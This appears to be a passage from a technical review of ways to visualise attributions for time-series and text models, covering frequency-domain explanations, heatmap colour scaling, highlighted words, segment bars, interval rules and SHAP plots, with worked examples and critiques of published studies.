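Some models respond to how often a signal repeats. Suppose a window of N steps contains five full cycles of a sine wave with amplitude A, so x[t] = A · s[t], where s[t] = sin(2π · 5t/N). The model measures the wave's power at this frequency by comparing the input with s[t] and with the matching cosine c[t]:

S = (2/N) Σ x[t] · s[t]

C = (2/N) Σ x[t] · c[t]

f(x) = S² + C²

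For this input S is A and C is zero, so the output is A². The slope at step t is (4A/N) · s[t], and gradient times input is

a[t] = (4A²/N) · s[t]² = (2A²/N) · (1 − cos(2π · 10t/N))

Squaring turns the troughs into peaks, so the attribution curve has ten equal bumps, one for each crest and one for each trough. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same bumps at half the height.

Between the bumps the attribution falls to zero, as if the model didn't use the moments when the wave crosses its midline. If the wave shifts by a quarter of a cycle, the output stays at A², but every bump moves to where the attribution was zero. A reader of the plot couldn't tell this model from one that detects ten separate events. An attribution over frequencies would be a single bar of height A² at five cycles.

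The attribution curve consists of a constant and a wave with ten cycles, so its Fourier transform, which splits a series into frequencies, has bars at zero and ten but none at five, the frequency the model used. *Right on Time* (2024), a method for correcting models through their explanations, gets its frequency explanations by applying a Fourier transform to the attribution curve, so it would give the wrong frequency for a model like this one.

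A sounder approach is to put the reverse transform in front of the model, as *Explanation Space* (2024) describes. The combined model takes frequencies as input, turns them back into a time series and runs the original model, so its output is the same as before. Any attribution method can then explain it in terms of frequencies. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, developed this idea into cross-domain integrated gradients, which works as follows:

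1. Choose a reversible transform and apply it to both the input and the baseline, to get the components of each.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline's components to the input's.
3. At points along the line, turn the components back into a time series, run the unchanged model, and compute the slope of the output with respect to each component.
4. Average each component's slopes and multiply by the distance it covered.

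The method is additive, like ordinary integrated gradients. Each frequency has a sine part and a cosine part, and Kechris and colleagues add the attributions for the two. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the line passes through the same series as in ordinary integrated gradients. The method therefore uses the same information about the model and only divides the total differently.

Kechris and colleagues' example from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, uses a different transform, independent component analysis. Each electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle movement and electrical noise. The transform separates the 19 channels into 19 components that are as statistically independent as possible. They applied their method to a published seizure detector. The component with most of the epileptic activity, a repeating pattern at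 about 4.5 cycles per second, received the highest attribution. The next four received much less, and the components with muscle activity received almost none.

To test the ranking, they deleted the top component from the first detected seizure in each recording session, which changed the seizure probability by 0.18 on average. Deleting a random component changed it by 0.008. Keeping only the top component changed it by 0.07, while keeping only a random one changed it by 0.44. These results are good evidence for the ranking, but they don't show whether components explain the detector better than time steps do.

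They did make that comparison for a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps and 9 for random frequencies. The test somewhat favored frequencies, since each one runs through the whole window and a pulse is concentrated in a few of them. Frequency attributions had a more practical benefit in a sample where the estimate was wrong by 27 beats per minute. The highest attributions were at frequencies unrelated to the heart, so a reader could tell that the estimate came from interference.

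However, a frequency bar doesn't show when the rhythm occurred. If a model returns the height of a lone spike, its attributions form one clean peak over time but spread almost evenly over all frequencies. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) argues that explaining a model in only one domain can mislead, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform still gives "clean-looking saliency maps".

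### Two moments that matter only together

The model f(x) = x[7] − x[5] measures the change in a signal between steps 5 and 7. If the signal is 3 at step 5 and 5 at step 7, the output is 2, and gradient times input gives attributions of −3 and 5. If the whole signal rises by 10, the output is still 2, but the attributions become −13 and 15. Both are larger in magnitude because the signal's level rose, even though the level has no effect on the output.

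Neither the 15 nor the −13 means much alone, though the −13 looks like strong evidence against the output. Setting the baseline to the average of the two measurements gives 1 and 1 in both cases, so the signal's level no longer affects the result. The plot still doesn't connect the two marks, and a reader would have no reason to pair them if they were a few hundred steps apart.

Jang and colleagues point out another difficulty that integrated gradients has with relations between steps. With a zero baseline, the method shrinks the whole series in proportion, so the path never includes a series in which step 5 has changed and step 7 has not. Their method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while shrinking the rest, and averages over many such choices. This can help when the model's response to one step depends on another. The subtraction has the same slopes everywhere,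 so TIMING also returns −3 and 5 for it.

Duplicate measurements cause the opposite error, a low attribution for something the model relies on. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters on data in which two channels were noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. When the copies were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), removing one measurement at a time attributed to the pair only 50% of what the forecast lost when both were removed. A version of SHAP attributed 104% to the pair. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results. Neighbouring time steps are often near-copies too, so an occlusion curve can stay low over a stretch that the model relies on.

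### Forecasts have two time axes

So far, each model has had one output. A forecaster that reads 24 hourly measurements and predicts the next six hours has six outputs, and each measurement can affect each output differently. That makes 24 × 6 = 144 attributions per channel, but a single curve can show only 24.

Suppose the model predicts each hour by mixing the latest measurement with the one from the same hour a day earlier. The weight on the latest falls from 0.9 for the first hour ahead to 0.4 for the sixth. If every measurement is exactly 1 above the baseline, the attributions equal the weights:

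| Input step | 1 h ahead | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 7 to 23, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

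The diagonal is the daily cycle, which is visible only because the grid plots input time against output time. The last column shows what a single averaged curve would look like, with a tall peak at step 24 and a slight rise at the start. For the forecast six hours ahead, the measurement from the day before matters more than the latest one, at 0.6 against 0.4, but a reader who saw only the averaged curve would conclude that the model depends almost entirely on the latest measurement.

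*Right on Time* averages over the forecast steps in this way so that it can treat forecasters like classifiers. Attributions of opposite sign can also cancel in the average, as they can across channels. A single curve is easier to defend if it explains one specific property of the forecast, which the caption can name. *PAX-TS* (2025), for example, explains the forecast's maximum.

Zhao and colleagues explain the forecast's error, so a positive attribution means that a measurement made the forecast more accurate. They keep a separate attribution for every combination of input step, channel and forecast step. On climate data with 14 channels, 24 input steps and 24 forecast steps, this gives 8,064 attributions per sample. The forecast step mattered on this data, because for two of the three networks the ranking of the channels did not settle until the forecast reached 16 or 17 hours ahead.

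To make so many numbers readable, Zhao and colleagues plot two averages of their absolute values, one over input time and one over forecast time. In the example above, the first would be the last column of the table and the second would be a flat line, so again neither would show the diagonal.

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) plot the full grid of 128 input steps by 72 forecast steps. On weather data, an existing SHAP-based method produced a fragmented grid, while their own method produced a smooth one, which they consider easier to read. Much of the smoothness comes from the formula. For each forecast step, the score is a running total of changes in the model's internal state, with exponentially decaying weights. These terms are never negative, so the scores can only move in one direction along the input axis, whatever the model has learned.

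The method did well when Li and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring inputs with average values. On the weather data, 96% of the forecast steps changed enough to pass their test, against 65% for the SHAP-based method. So the method probably found inputs that matter. But it could never produce a diagonal like the one in the table, where the score for the sixth hour is high at step 6, zero from step 7 to step 23, and high again at step 24.

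## Heatmaps over signals and words

A heatmap draws nothing between time steps, so it avoids the false slopes and crossings of an attribution curve. But its appearance depends on which attribution value gets the darkest colour, a choice readers seldom notice.

### Five ways to colour a signal

The colour can go on the measurements themselves. Schlegel and Keim describe a display of this kind from van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms* (2017). It replaces the line of a line plot with an enlarged circle at each time step, coloured on a scale from blue through green to red.

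Such circles easily overlap. Each heartbeat in that study has 216 time steps, so the centres are two pixels apart in a panel 432 pixels wide. If the circles are ten pixels across and the signal is flat, each new circle covers all but a thin crescent of the one before. The crescent is at the circle's left edge, so the colour appears about two steps too early. If the circles also grow with attribution, a large one can completely hide several small ones. Drawing the largest attributions last keeps them visible but can hide the small ones.

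The colour scale can also mislead. On a blue-green-red scale, the brightest colours are the intermediate cyan and yellow, so middling attributions can stand out more than the highest ones.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby asked a cardiologist to help interpret their displays and concluded that the highlighted parts fitted medical theory well. However, they had tried many settings for each attribution method and showed the results they found most informative, which weakens this evidence. Two of their methods also disagreed about heartbeats driven by a pacemaker, with one highlighting the pacemaker's narrow spike and the other the drop after the main peak. Their displays of multichannel recordings from intensive care patients were too convoluted to interpret.

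A coloured line avoids the overlap. *TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) uses this design. Schlegel and Keim point out that a scale from white to red makes the line hard to see. On a white page, the parts with the lowest attributions vanish, so the reader can't check whether they contained an event that had no effect on the output. A thin grey line underneath keeps those parts visible.

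Steep stretches also get more colour than flat ones. If the time steps are five pixels apart, a step on a flat stretch gets five pixels of coloured line, while a step where the signal jumps by 100 pixels gets about 100. The main spike of a heartbeat would therefore show about 20 times as much red as a flat stretch with the same attribution. The line has one fewer segment than there are time steps, so if each segment takes the colour of the step where it starts, the last attribution never appears. In the running example, that is the 0.09 at step 12.

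In *TSViz*, a pale channel turned out to matter. A network predicted internet traffic from two channels, the traffic itself and its change from one step to the next. The second channel had low attributions. Siddiqui and colleagues then searched for the input changes, of at most 0.1 per value, that would alter the forecast most. In their example, the forecast moved from −0.98 to −0.28, mainly because of changes to the second channel. The test is somewhat artificial, because the two channels can't change separately in real data, but the network clearly didn't ignore the second channel, despite its low attributions.

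A coloured background gives every time step the same area, regardless of the signal's value. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) used this design to compare five attribution methods and drew boxes around parts of the signal where the choice of method mattered. Schlegel and Keim later wrote that the lines in these plots were rather small and the heatmaps large, so non-experts would need more time to understand the plots.

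Readers can't tell from the colours of the five heatmaps that some of the methods behind them performed worse than others. In a perturbation test on ten datasets, the researchers set the most highly attributed values to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. For the networks based on ResNet, a common architecture, accuracy fell by an average of 0.29 with SHAP and 0.02 with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input. Changing randomly chosen values reduced accuracy by 0.13, so LIME did worse than chance at finding values that mattered.

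Backgrounds also cause problems with long recordings. When several time steps share one column of pixels, the software has to combine them, and the result depends on the order of operations. If half the attributions in a column are 0.4 and half are −0.4, averaging them before colouring gives white, the colour for no influence, while colouring them first and mixing the colours gives purple, which isn't on the scale. Showing the value furthest from zero in each column at least preserves isolated peaks, but the caption should mention this choice.

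A grid shows the attributions without the signal, so the two don't compete. Schlegel and Keim describe one that Assaf and Schumann published in 2019 for models that work with energy consumption. Its colours run from blue for small attributions to red for large ones. Patterns across channels are easy to spot, but the reader can't see what the measurements were at the time. The colours are also easy to misread, because on the usual scale for signed attributions blue means evidence against the output. A similar grid by Viton and colleagues uses black for zero, so on a white page the cells that mattered least can be the most conspicuous.

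(If the rows are samples instead of channels, the grid becomes a dense-pixel display like the one Schlegel and Keim built for whole datasets.)

In the fifth design, *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) draws a band of varying width around the signal. Schlegel and Keim like it because the wide parts attract attention while the narrow ones remain visible. The differences in width also remain visible when printed in black and white.

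Using width and colour together exaggerates differences, however. The attribution at step 5 of the running example is 4.4 times the one at step 12. If the band at step 5 is 4.4 times as wide and its colour 4.4 times as strong, it has about 20 times as much colour in total. A band with a fixed vertical width also looks thinner where the signal is steep.

*timeXplain* applies SHAP to slices of nearly equal length, so the band shows one value for each whole slice. Mujkanovic and colleagues give an example in which a slice is long enough to contain several peaks, and the colour doesn't show which of them mattered. They warn that only a small part of a highlighted slice may be important.

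In their main example, the series records the hand of an actor who either draws a gun or only points a finger, and the heatmaps explain two classifiers that had to recognise the draw. For one classifier, most of the colour is at the end, where a dip would have appeared if the actor had lowered the arm differently. For the other, it is mainly on the draw. Both findings agreed with earlier research on these classifiers. Because the signal is visible, a reader who knows what the actor did can match each coloured stretch to a movement, which would be impossible with a grid.

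### From numbers to colours

All five designs need a rule that turns attributions into colours. A sound one takes five steps:

1. Decide whether to keep the sign. Signed attributions need a diverging scale, the kind with a neutral middle. Absolute values need a sequential scale, which runs from pale to dark.
2. Choose a single limit, R, for all the figures that readers will compare. The simplest choice is the largest absolute attribution in any of them.
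3. Divide each attribution by R. On a diverging scale, 0 then gets the neutral colour, 1 the darkest red and −1 the darkest blue.
4. If a few outliers make everything else pale, choose a smaller R and give every value beyond it the end colour. This is called clamping.
5. Print the colour scale with its numbers, and say in the caption how many values were clamped and how large the largest was.

Most plotting software instead assigns the two end colours to the smallest and largest values in the figure by default, which puts the neutral colour halfway between them. In the running example, that midpoint is 0.025, close enough to zero to do little harm. But if the attribution at step 6 were −0.02 instead of −0.35, the neutral colour would be at 0.19. The attribution of 0.09 at step 12 would then be blue, as if that step had lowered the output.

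*TSViz* uses a sequential scale. Siddiqui and colleagues take the absolute value of each gradient, because they are interested only in its size, and then apply min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)

The largest value always becomes 1 and the smallest 0. This makes it easy to see where attribution is concentrated but removes all information about its size, as automatic scaling does for a curve without tick labels.

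This matters because gradients shrink when a classifier is very confident. Siddiqui and colleagues show that, with two classes, the gradient of the predicted probability p contains the factor p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradients can be 250 times smaller for the confident prediction. Min-max scaling stretches both sets of gradients to the full range of colours. As p approaches 1, the heatmap may show little more than rounding errors, coloured the same dark red as much larger gradients.

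Applying min-max scaling to signed attributions is worse. In the running example, −0.35 becomes 0 and zero becomes 0.47. On a scale from pale to dark, step 6 would be the palest, although its measurement lowered the output the most. The two steps with no influence would get a medium shade.

The choice of R can make the same attribution conspicuous or invisible. For each attribution, the table shows how much of the positive or negative half of a diverging scale it uses.

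| Time step | Attribution | R = 0.4 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | −0.35 | 87.5% | 8.75% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 22.5% | 2.25% |

The value of 0.09 at step 12 is clearly pink on the first scale, about 22% of the way to full red, and practically white on the second, about 2% of the way. A typical scale has 256 colours, 128 on each side of zero. With R at 4, step 12 is only three shades from neutral, and steps 5 and 7 are less than one shade apart.

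A single attribution of 4 in another figure forces this choice. Keeping R at 0.4 and clamping the outlier keeps the colours in the running example distinguishable, but the outlier then looks the same as step 5, although it is ten times as large. A common compromise is to set R at the 99th percentile of the absolute values, which clamps about five steps in a series of 500. If the explanation consists of five isolated peaks, they will all have the same colour, and the reader can't tell which mattered most.

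A shared colour limit makes sense only for attributions in the same units. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide up a change in the output, while a plain gradient gives the change in output per unit of input, so a common scale for them would be meaningless. It is better to scale each method separately, say so, and compare only the positions of the colours. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a review that identified six such frameworks, reports that the same method can give substantially different explanations in different frameworks. A difference between two published heatmaps may therefore come from the software.

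### When colour works better than position

Position works better than colour for reading single values, but some tasks require combining many values. In *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*, Correll, Albers and colleagues (2012) tested whether people could find the month with the highest average sales. According to Witt and Warden (2021), participants answered correctly more often with colour than with a line graph, and results like this led to a recommendation to prefer colour over position.

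The likely reason is that people can average colours over an area at a glance. A line graph doesn't show the average height of a stretch, so the reader has to estimate it, and the line's ups and downs bias the estimate.

The recommendation is too broad, though, because whether position or colour works better depends on the question. *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization* (Albers, Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compared eight designs on six tasks. Designs based on position did better for finding the highest value, the lowest value or the range, while those based on colour did better for judging averages and how widely the values were spread.

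Adnan and colleagues added area to the comparison in 2016. Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, describe the experiment. It included four tasks: finding the highest value, finding the lowest, comparing the totals of two parts of a series, and finding the part with the smallest upward trend. People gave area lower ratings than position and colour for most tasks but high ones for comparing totals. The area design was an icicle plot, in which a larger block shows the total of the smaller blocks beneath it, so readers didn't have to add anything up. That advantage probably comes from drawing the totals, and a line plot or heatmap could show totals too. (Shao and colleagues' own ratings came from GPT-4V, a language model, and aren't evidence about human readers.)

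These results suggest showing attributions by position when readers need to find the time step that mattered most. Colour should be better for finding the heartbeat with the highest average attribution, which is also the one with the highest total if the heartbeats are equally long.

Unlike sales figures, attributions can be negative, and red and blue don't cancel out visually. Steps 5 to 7 of the running example average 0.143, which would be light red. But the strip shows dark red, dark blue and dark red, and a reader who blends them will get something purplish. So colour may well lose its advantage for showing averages when positive and negative attributions alternate. It is safer to calculate the average for each heartbeat and colour the whole beat accordingly.

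### How design and colour scale affect readers

The most detailed evidence on attribution heatmaps comes from photographs, not time series. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether saliency maps, which give each pixel an attribution, matched the object in a photograph. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions. A third of the people saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines and a third as masks, which show only the pixels with attributions above a threshold.

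In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map and selected all that captured the object well. The versions showed the same attributions and differed only in display settings, such as the mask's threshold or the two values at which the heatmap's colours were clamped. Participants still usually accepted some and rejected others.

People accepted an average of 3.6 versions of maps that covered too much and 2.4 versions of maps that covered too little. As the overlap between map and object improved, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. With a heatmap, people could discount the darker regions around an object, while a mask showed everything above the threshold as equally important.

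For heatmaps, the lower clamping value had the strongest effect on people's judgements. When a map covered too much, people tended to prefer versions with a higher value, which removed the weaker regions around the object. A researcher who adjusts this value until the heatmap looks right can easily mislead people unintentionally, by making the model appear more focused than its attributions suggest. The same could happen with an ECG, where a high value would leave colour only on the main spike.

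Heatmaps and five-level contours did not differ significantly, although people found contours somewhat more demanding. A few distinct shades might therefore work as well as a continuous scale, and they are easier to match to a key. But participants in this test judged whether a map fitted an object, whereas participants in forward-simulation studies with highlighted series predict what a model will do. Most time series also lack the recognisable objects with visible outlines found in photographs.

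Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, studied colour scales and people with visual impairments, again with photographs. They recruited 455 people online, 78 of whom reported an impairment, in most cases colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 photographs with heatmaps and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The heatmaps used three scales:

- BWR, which runs from blue through white to red.
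- Coolwarm, a softer version of the same idea.
- Cividis, which runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

People with impairments felt less confident and reported more effort with all three color scales, including Cividis. The groups' ratings of how efficient the task felt differed by 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm, on a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group gave higher ratings than everyone in the other. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups or color scales.

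That last result means little, because average accuracy was 51.4%, barely better than guessing. A task that hardly anyone can do with any of the scales can't show which scale helps. The finding about Cividis is also less certain than it looks. The reported p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are far too large for effects of this size in groups of 377 and 78, so these comparisons may rest on many fewer people. Cividis may also have suited the data poorly, since it has no neutral middle colour and some attributions in the study were signed.

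The study is a good reason to test a colour scale with the people who will use it, but not to abandon accessible colours. Red and green are a bad pair for the two signs because the most common forms of colour blindness make them hard to tell apart. Red and blue are better. In a black-and-white printout, though, both ends of the scale turn dark grey, and step 6 of the running example looks like its neighbours. A small plus or minus in the strongest cells would still show the sign.

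### Highlighted words

A sentence is also a sequence, and the usual way to explain a language model's output is to colour the background of each word by its attribution. The colours must be fairly pale to keep the text readable, which leaves fewer distinguishable shades than on a strip behind a signal.

Words also differ in width. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and "bad" and "disappointing" both have an attribution of 0.3. Their backgrounds have the same shade, but in a fixed-width font, "disappointing" has more than four times the coloured area.

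Long words can also get a darker shade because many language models split them into pieces, each with its own attribution, and the software may add these together. If "disappointing" consists of three pieces with 0.1 each, the word gets 0.3 when the software adds them and 0.1 when it averages them. For an additive method, adding is correct because it keeps the total the same.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read such displays in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed laypeople sentences with highlighted words and asked how important each word had been to the model. The colours already showed each word's importance, but factors unrelated to attribution, such as word length, still influenced the ratings.

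One remedy they tried was to estimate how much people over- or underrate each word and adjust its colour to compensate. Another was to replace the highlighting with bars. Both reduced the influence of some of the factors. Unlike bars, though, the adjusted colours no longer match the attributions, so anyone who reads values off the colour scale will get them wrong.

In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that how important people thought a word was also depended on how the words next to it were highlighted. The effect varied with whether the neighbour was on the left or right, and whether the two words formed a phrase. This makes sense, since people read "not good" as a unit and may not keep the two colours apart. The researchers question whether explanations of text should keep giving each word its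 own score.

Uneven sampling of a time series can produce the same effect as differences in word length, much as it distorts the area under a curve. In the blood pressure example, with equal attributions at hours 0, 1, 2 and 12, if each strip of colour extends halfway to the readings on either side, the strip for hour 2 is 5.5 times as wide as the one for hour 1. The studies of text suggest that readers would overrate the reading at hour 2, though nobody seems to have tested this with time series. Giving every reading a narrow strip of the same width and leaving the gaps blank avoids the risk.

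## Bars, segments and interval rules

Bars also give each time step its own mark, but they show attribution by length, which people read more accurately than colour. The length is meaningful only if every bar starts at zero. In this drawing of the running example, time runs down the page, with positive attributions to the right of the zero line and negative ones to the left. Each block stands for 0.02, with partial blocks rounded up.

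```
 1                   |█
 2                  █|
 3                   |██
 4                   |
 5                   |████████████████████
 6 ██████████████████|
 7                   |███████████████████
 8                   |███
 9                  █|
10                   |█
11                   |
12                   |█████
```

In a bar chart, nothing joins step 5 to step 6, so there is no slope to misread and no point between them where influence seems to cross zero. Readers may also be less inclined to look for a trend, since most students who saw bars in Zacks and Tversky's experiment compared separate values.

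Bars don't solve the sampling-rate problem, since doubling how often a sensor records can still halve their length. Long series also remain a problem. In a panel 1,000 pixels wide, 500 bars get two pixels each, and without gaps they merge into a solid shape whose outline looks much like an attribution curve.

Software designed for tables often sorts bars by size. In the running example, that would put steps 5, 7, 6 and 12 at the top. The ranking is easy to read, but the reader no longer sees that the three largest attributions are at consecutive time steps.

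### Stacked bars around a forecast

*mTSeer* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which compares five forecasting models, uses bars to show how each channel moved a forecast. A line shows the forecasts, plotted by the time of the forecast, not of the input. Each point on the line has a stack of boxes, one per channel, whose heights come from SHAP values. Red boxes below the line show channels that raised the forecast, and blue boxes above it show channels that lowered it. The largest boxes are closest to the line.

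This looks upside down until the reader thinks of the red boxes as pushing the line up from below and the blue boxes as pushing it down from above. The ends of the stacks are harder to interpret. In the running example, stacking the attributions this way around the output of 0.80 would extend the positive ones down to −0.18 and the negative ones up to 1.18, neither of which is a possible probability. The stack also doesn't mark the baseline output of 0.20.

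Xu and colleagues considered three alternatives. A separate line for each channel was cluttered and didn't show the channels' combined effect. Stacked bars sorted by size made it hard to follow one channel over time, because its place in the stack kept changing. Stacked bars in a fixed order solved that, and the system offers them as a second view. The main design still sorts its boxes by size and uses colour to show the sign, so readers have to hover over a box to find out which channel it represents, which they can't do in a printed figure.

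Each box also averages over the input's time steps, so it can't show which measurement mattered. To see that, the user clicks on a stack and opens another view, which plots every channel's attributions as a line. In a case study with stock indexes, this view traced a forecast that was too high on 16 July to a spike in the Japanese index the day before.

Two experts tried the system for an hour each, after a half-hour introduction. They found it informative, but both needed a while to understand the boxes. They didn't compare the boxes with plain bars, so it isn't clear that the stacking helped.

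The design doesn't suit series with a single channel because each forecast has only one box, which leaves nothing to stack unless each input step gets its own box. Schlegel and Keim attribute the problem to a lack of additivity, but SHAP values add up regardless of the number of channels.

### One bar for several time steps

Grouping neighbouring steps into segments reduces the number of bars. It can also match how people think about the signal, since a cardiologist is more likely to ask about a heartbeat than about one of its 200 measurements. *Implet* (2025) similarly argues for explaining models through subsequences, because single-step attributions can be hard to interpret when there are so many of them.

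A segment's value can be either the sum of its steps' attributions or the attribution it receives when the method treats it as a single input, and the two can differ. For example, suppose a model multiplies three measurements, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. SHAP gives each measurement one third of the output, so the first two add up to 0.67. If SHAP treats those two as one segment, it splits the output equally between the segment and the third measurement, so the segment gets 0.50. Both sets of values add up to the model's output, so the caption should identify which calculation produced them.

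The analyst also has to choose the boundaries. The simplest choice is segments of equal length. Boundaries can also follow events, such as heartbeats, or fall where the signal changes its behaviour. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) offers six ways to segment a series for its version of LIME, which explains forecasts. The table shows how much the choice matters in the running example.

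| Division | Steps | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 1 to 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | 4 to 6 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| | 7 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| | 10 to 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Around the peaks | 1 to 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | 5 to 7 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| | 8 to 12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With equal segments, the attributions for steps 4 to 6 sum to only 0.05, so these steps seem to have had hardly any effect, although they include the largest attribution in the series. Moving the segment one step to the right raises its sum to 0.43.

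Even with sensible boundaries, summing the attributions in a segment hides cancellation between positive and negative values. Steps 5 to 7 make a net contribution of 0.43 to the output, but their absolute attributions sum to 1.13. A figure should show both totals. It can do this with a bar of 0.78 to the right of zero for the positive attributions and one of 0.35 to the left for the negative ones, since the bar lengths differ by 0.43 and add up to 1.13.

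Longer segments also tend to have larger sums because they contain more steps. Averaging over the steps in each segment corrects for this, but the averages no longer add up to the change in output. It is better to set the segment boundaries before looking at the attributions, because anyone who sets them afterwards can make almost any part of the signal look important or unimportant.

*InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to help choose the segments. It starts with small segments of equal length and scores each with a version of integrated gradients. It then repeatedly merges two neighbouring segments, guided by gains in how well the segments discriminate and how faithful the explanation is to the model. Tran and colleagues describe it as the first method to use information from the model to improve the segments for time series.

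InteDisUX was more faithful than LIME-based methods on 12 datasets and more robust on 8 of them. It chooses which segments to merge partly for faithfulness, so that result is less surprising. LIME was also a weak baseline in Schlegel and colleagues' perturbation test, where it did worse than chance for one type of network. Neither faithfulness nor robustness shows whether people understand the merged segments better than the original ones.

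A follow-up method, *MIX* (Tran, 2025), scores segments using overlapping windows, which should make the result depend less on any single set of boundaries. But overlapping windows can mislead in a plot, because three-step sums drawn at the centre of each window are a moving average multiplied by three, with the same displaced peaks.

### Interval rules

A highlight shows where the influential measurements are. It doesn't show what values they would need to have for the prediction to stay the same. Mozolewski (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, makes this objection to heatmaps and proposes interval rules instead. One of his examples is a heartbeat from a dataset called ECG200. In plain form, its rule is that the model predicts class 0 if three conditions hold:

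- The signal is between −1.7 and 0.5 at steps 4 to 6.
- It is between −2.2 and −1.1 at steps 10 and 11.
- It is between 0.2 and 1.4 at steps 22 to 30.

The values are measured in standard deviations from the average. In a plot, each condition is a vertical red mark at its time step, and a signal meets all the conditions if it passes through every mark. A second line can show a heartbeat from the other class that misses some of them.

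Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, describe how to turn attributions into such rules:

1. Compute attributions with SHAP or LIME and keep the time steps with the largest absolute values, for example the top 10%.
2. Vary the measurements at those steps together at random, each within a set distance of its real value, and run the model on every variation.
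3. For each step, find a range of values within which the predicted class stays the same.
4. Join the ranges into one rule that requires all of them.
5. Test the rule on other samples. Coverage is the share of samples that satisfy it, and confidence is the share of those for which the model predicts the same class.

Readers can check a rule by taking another heartbeat and seeing whether it meets the conditions. But the conversion discards the sign and size of each attribution, which signed bars show. Because the first step of the conversion ignores the sign, a rule for the running example would probably list steps 5, 6 and 7 as equal conditions for the class, although the measurement at step 6 counted against it.

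The limits of a range can also look more meaningful than they are. If no variation changes the prediction, the range only reflects how far the software searched. The SHAP and LIME rules explain the same model's prediction for the same heartbeat, but at step 22 the SHAP rule requires a value between 0.15 and 0.97, and the LIME rule requires one between 0.20 and 0.93. The SHAP rule covers 14 steps and the LIME rule covers 36, but step 22 is the only one they share.

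Both rules have a confidence of 100% and a coverage of 2%. The test set was a quarter of ECG200's 200 heartbeats, so 2% is a single heartbeat. This is presumably the one the rules explain, in which case their confidence is automatically 100%. Anchor, a method that searches for rules directly, gives a rule for this heartbeat with only two conditions, a value of at most 0.58 at step 42 and at most 0.23 at step 51. Its confidence is lower, at 90%, but it covers 20% of the test set, which makes it more informative.

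The plain form of the SHAP rule is looser than the original, which has a separate range for each of its 14 steps. For example, a value of −1.5 at step 4 satisfies the plain rule, but the original requires a value above −0.92. The original's coverage and confidence therefore may not apply to the plain rule, which is the version people are most likely to read.

Across 43 datasets, Mozolewski and colleagues report a median confidence of 94% for rules from SHAP and 87% for those from LIME and from Anchor. The median number of conditions was 4.5 for SHAP, 5.4 for LIME and 2 for Anchor. Pooling the conditions from different methods gave a median of 42.6 conditions, too many to keep in mind. Mozolewski and colleagues did not test the rules with domain experts, so we don't yet know whether people find them clearer than highlights.

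### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

For bars, there is good evidence on how people read them, though not from time series. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran two experiments with 546 participants in total. They used tabular data: a model predicted the price of a house in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and SHAP explained the prediction. The experiments compared three displays:

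- A bar chart, in which every bar starts at zero.
- A waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended, so that they lead from the average prediction to the prediction for this house.
- A force plot, which packs the bars into a single strip, with positive and negative ones meeting at the prediction. It is essentially the mTSeer stack laid on its side.

Waterfalls and force plots make additivity visible, which plain bars don't. Collaris and colleagues therefore expected them to do better.

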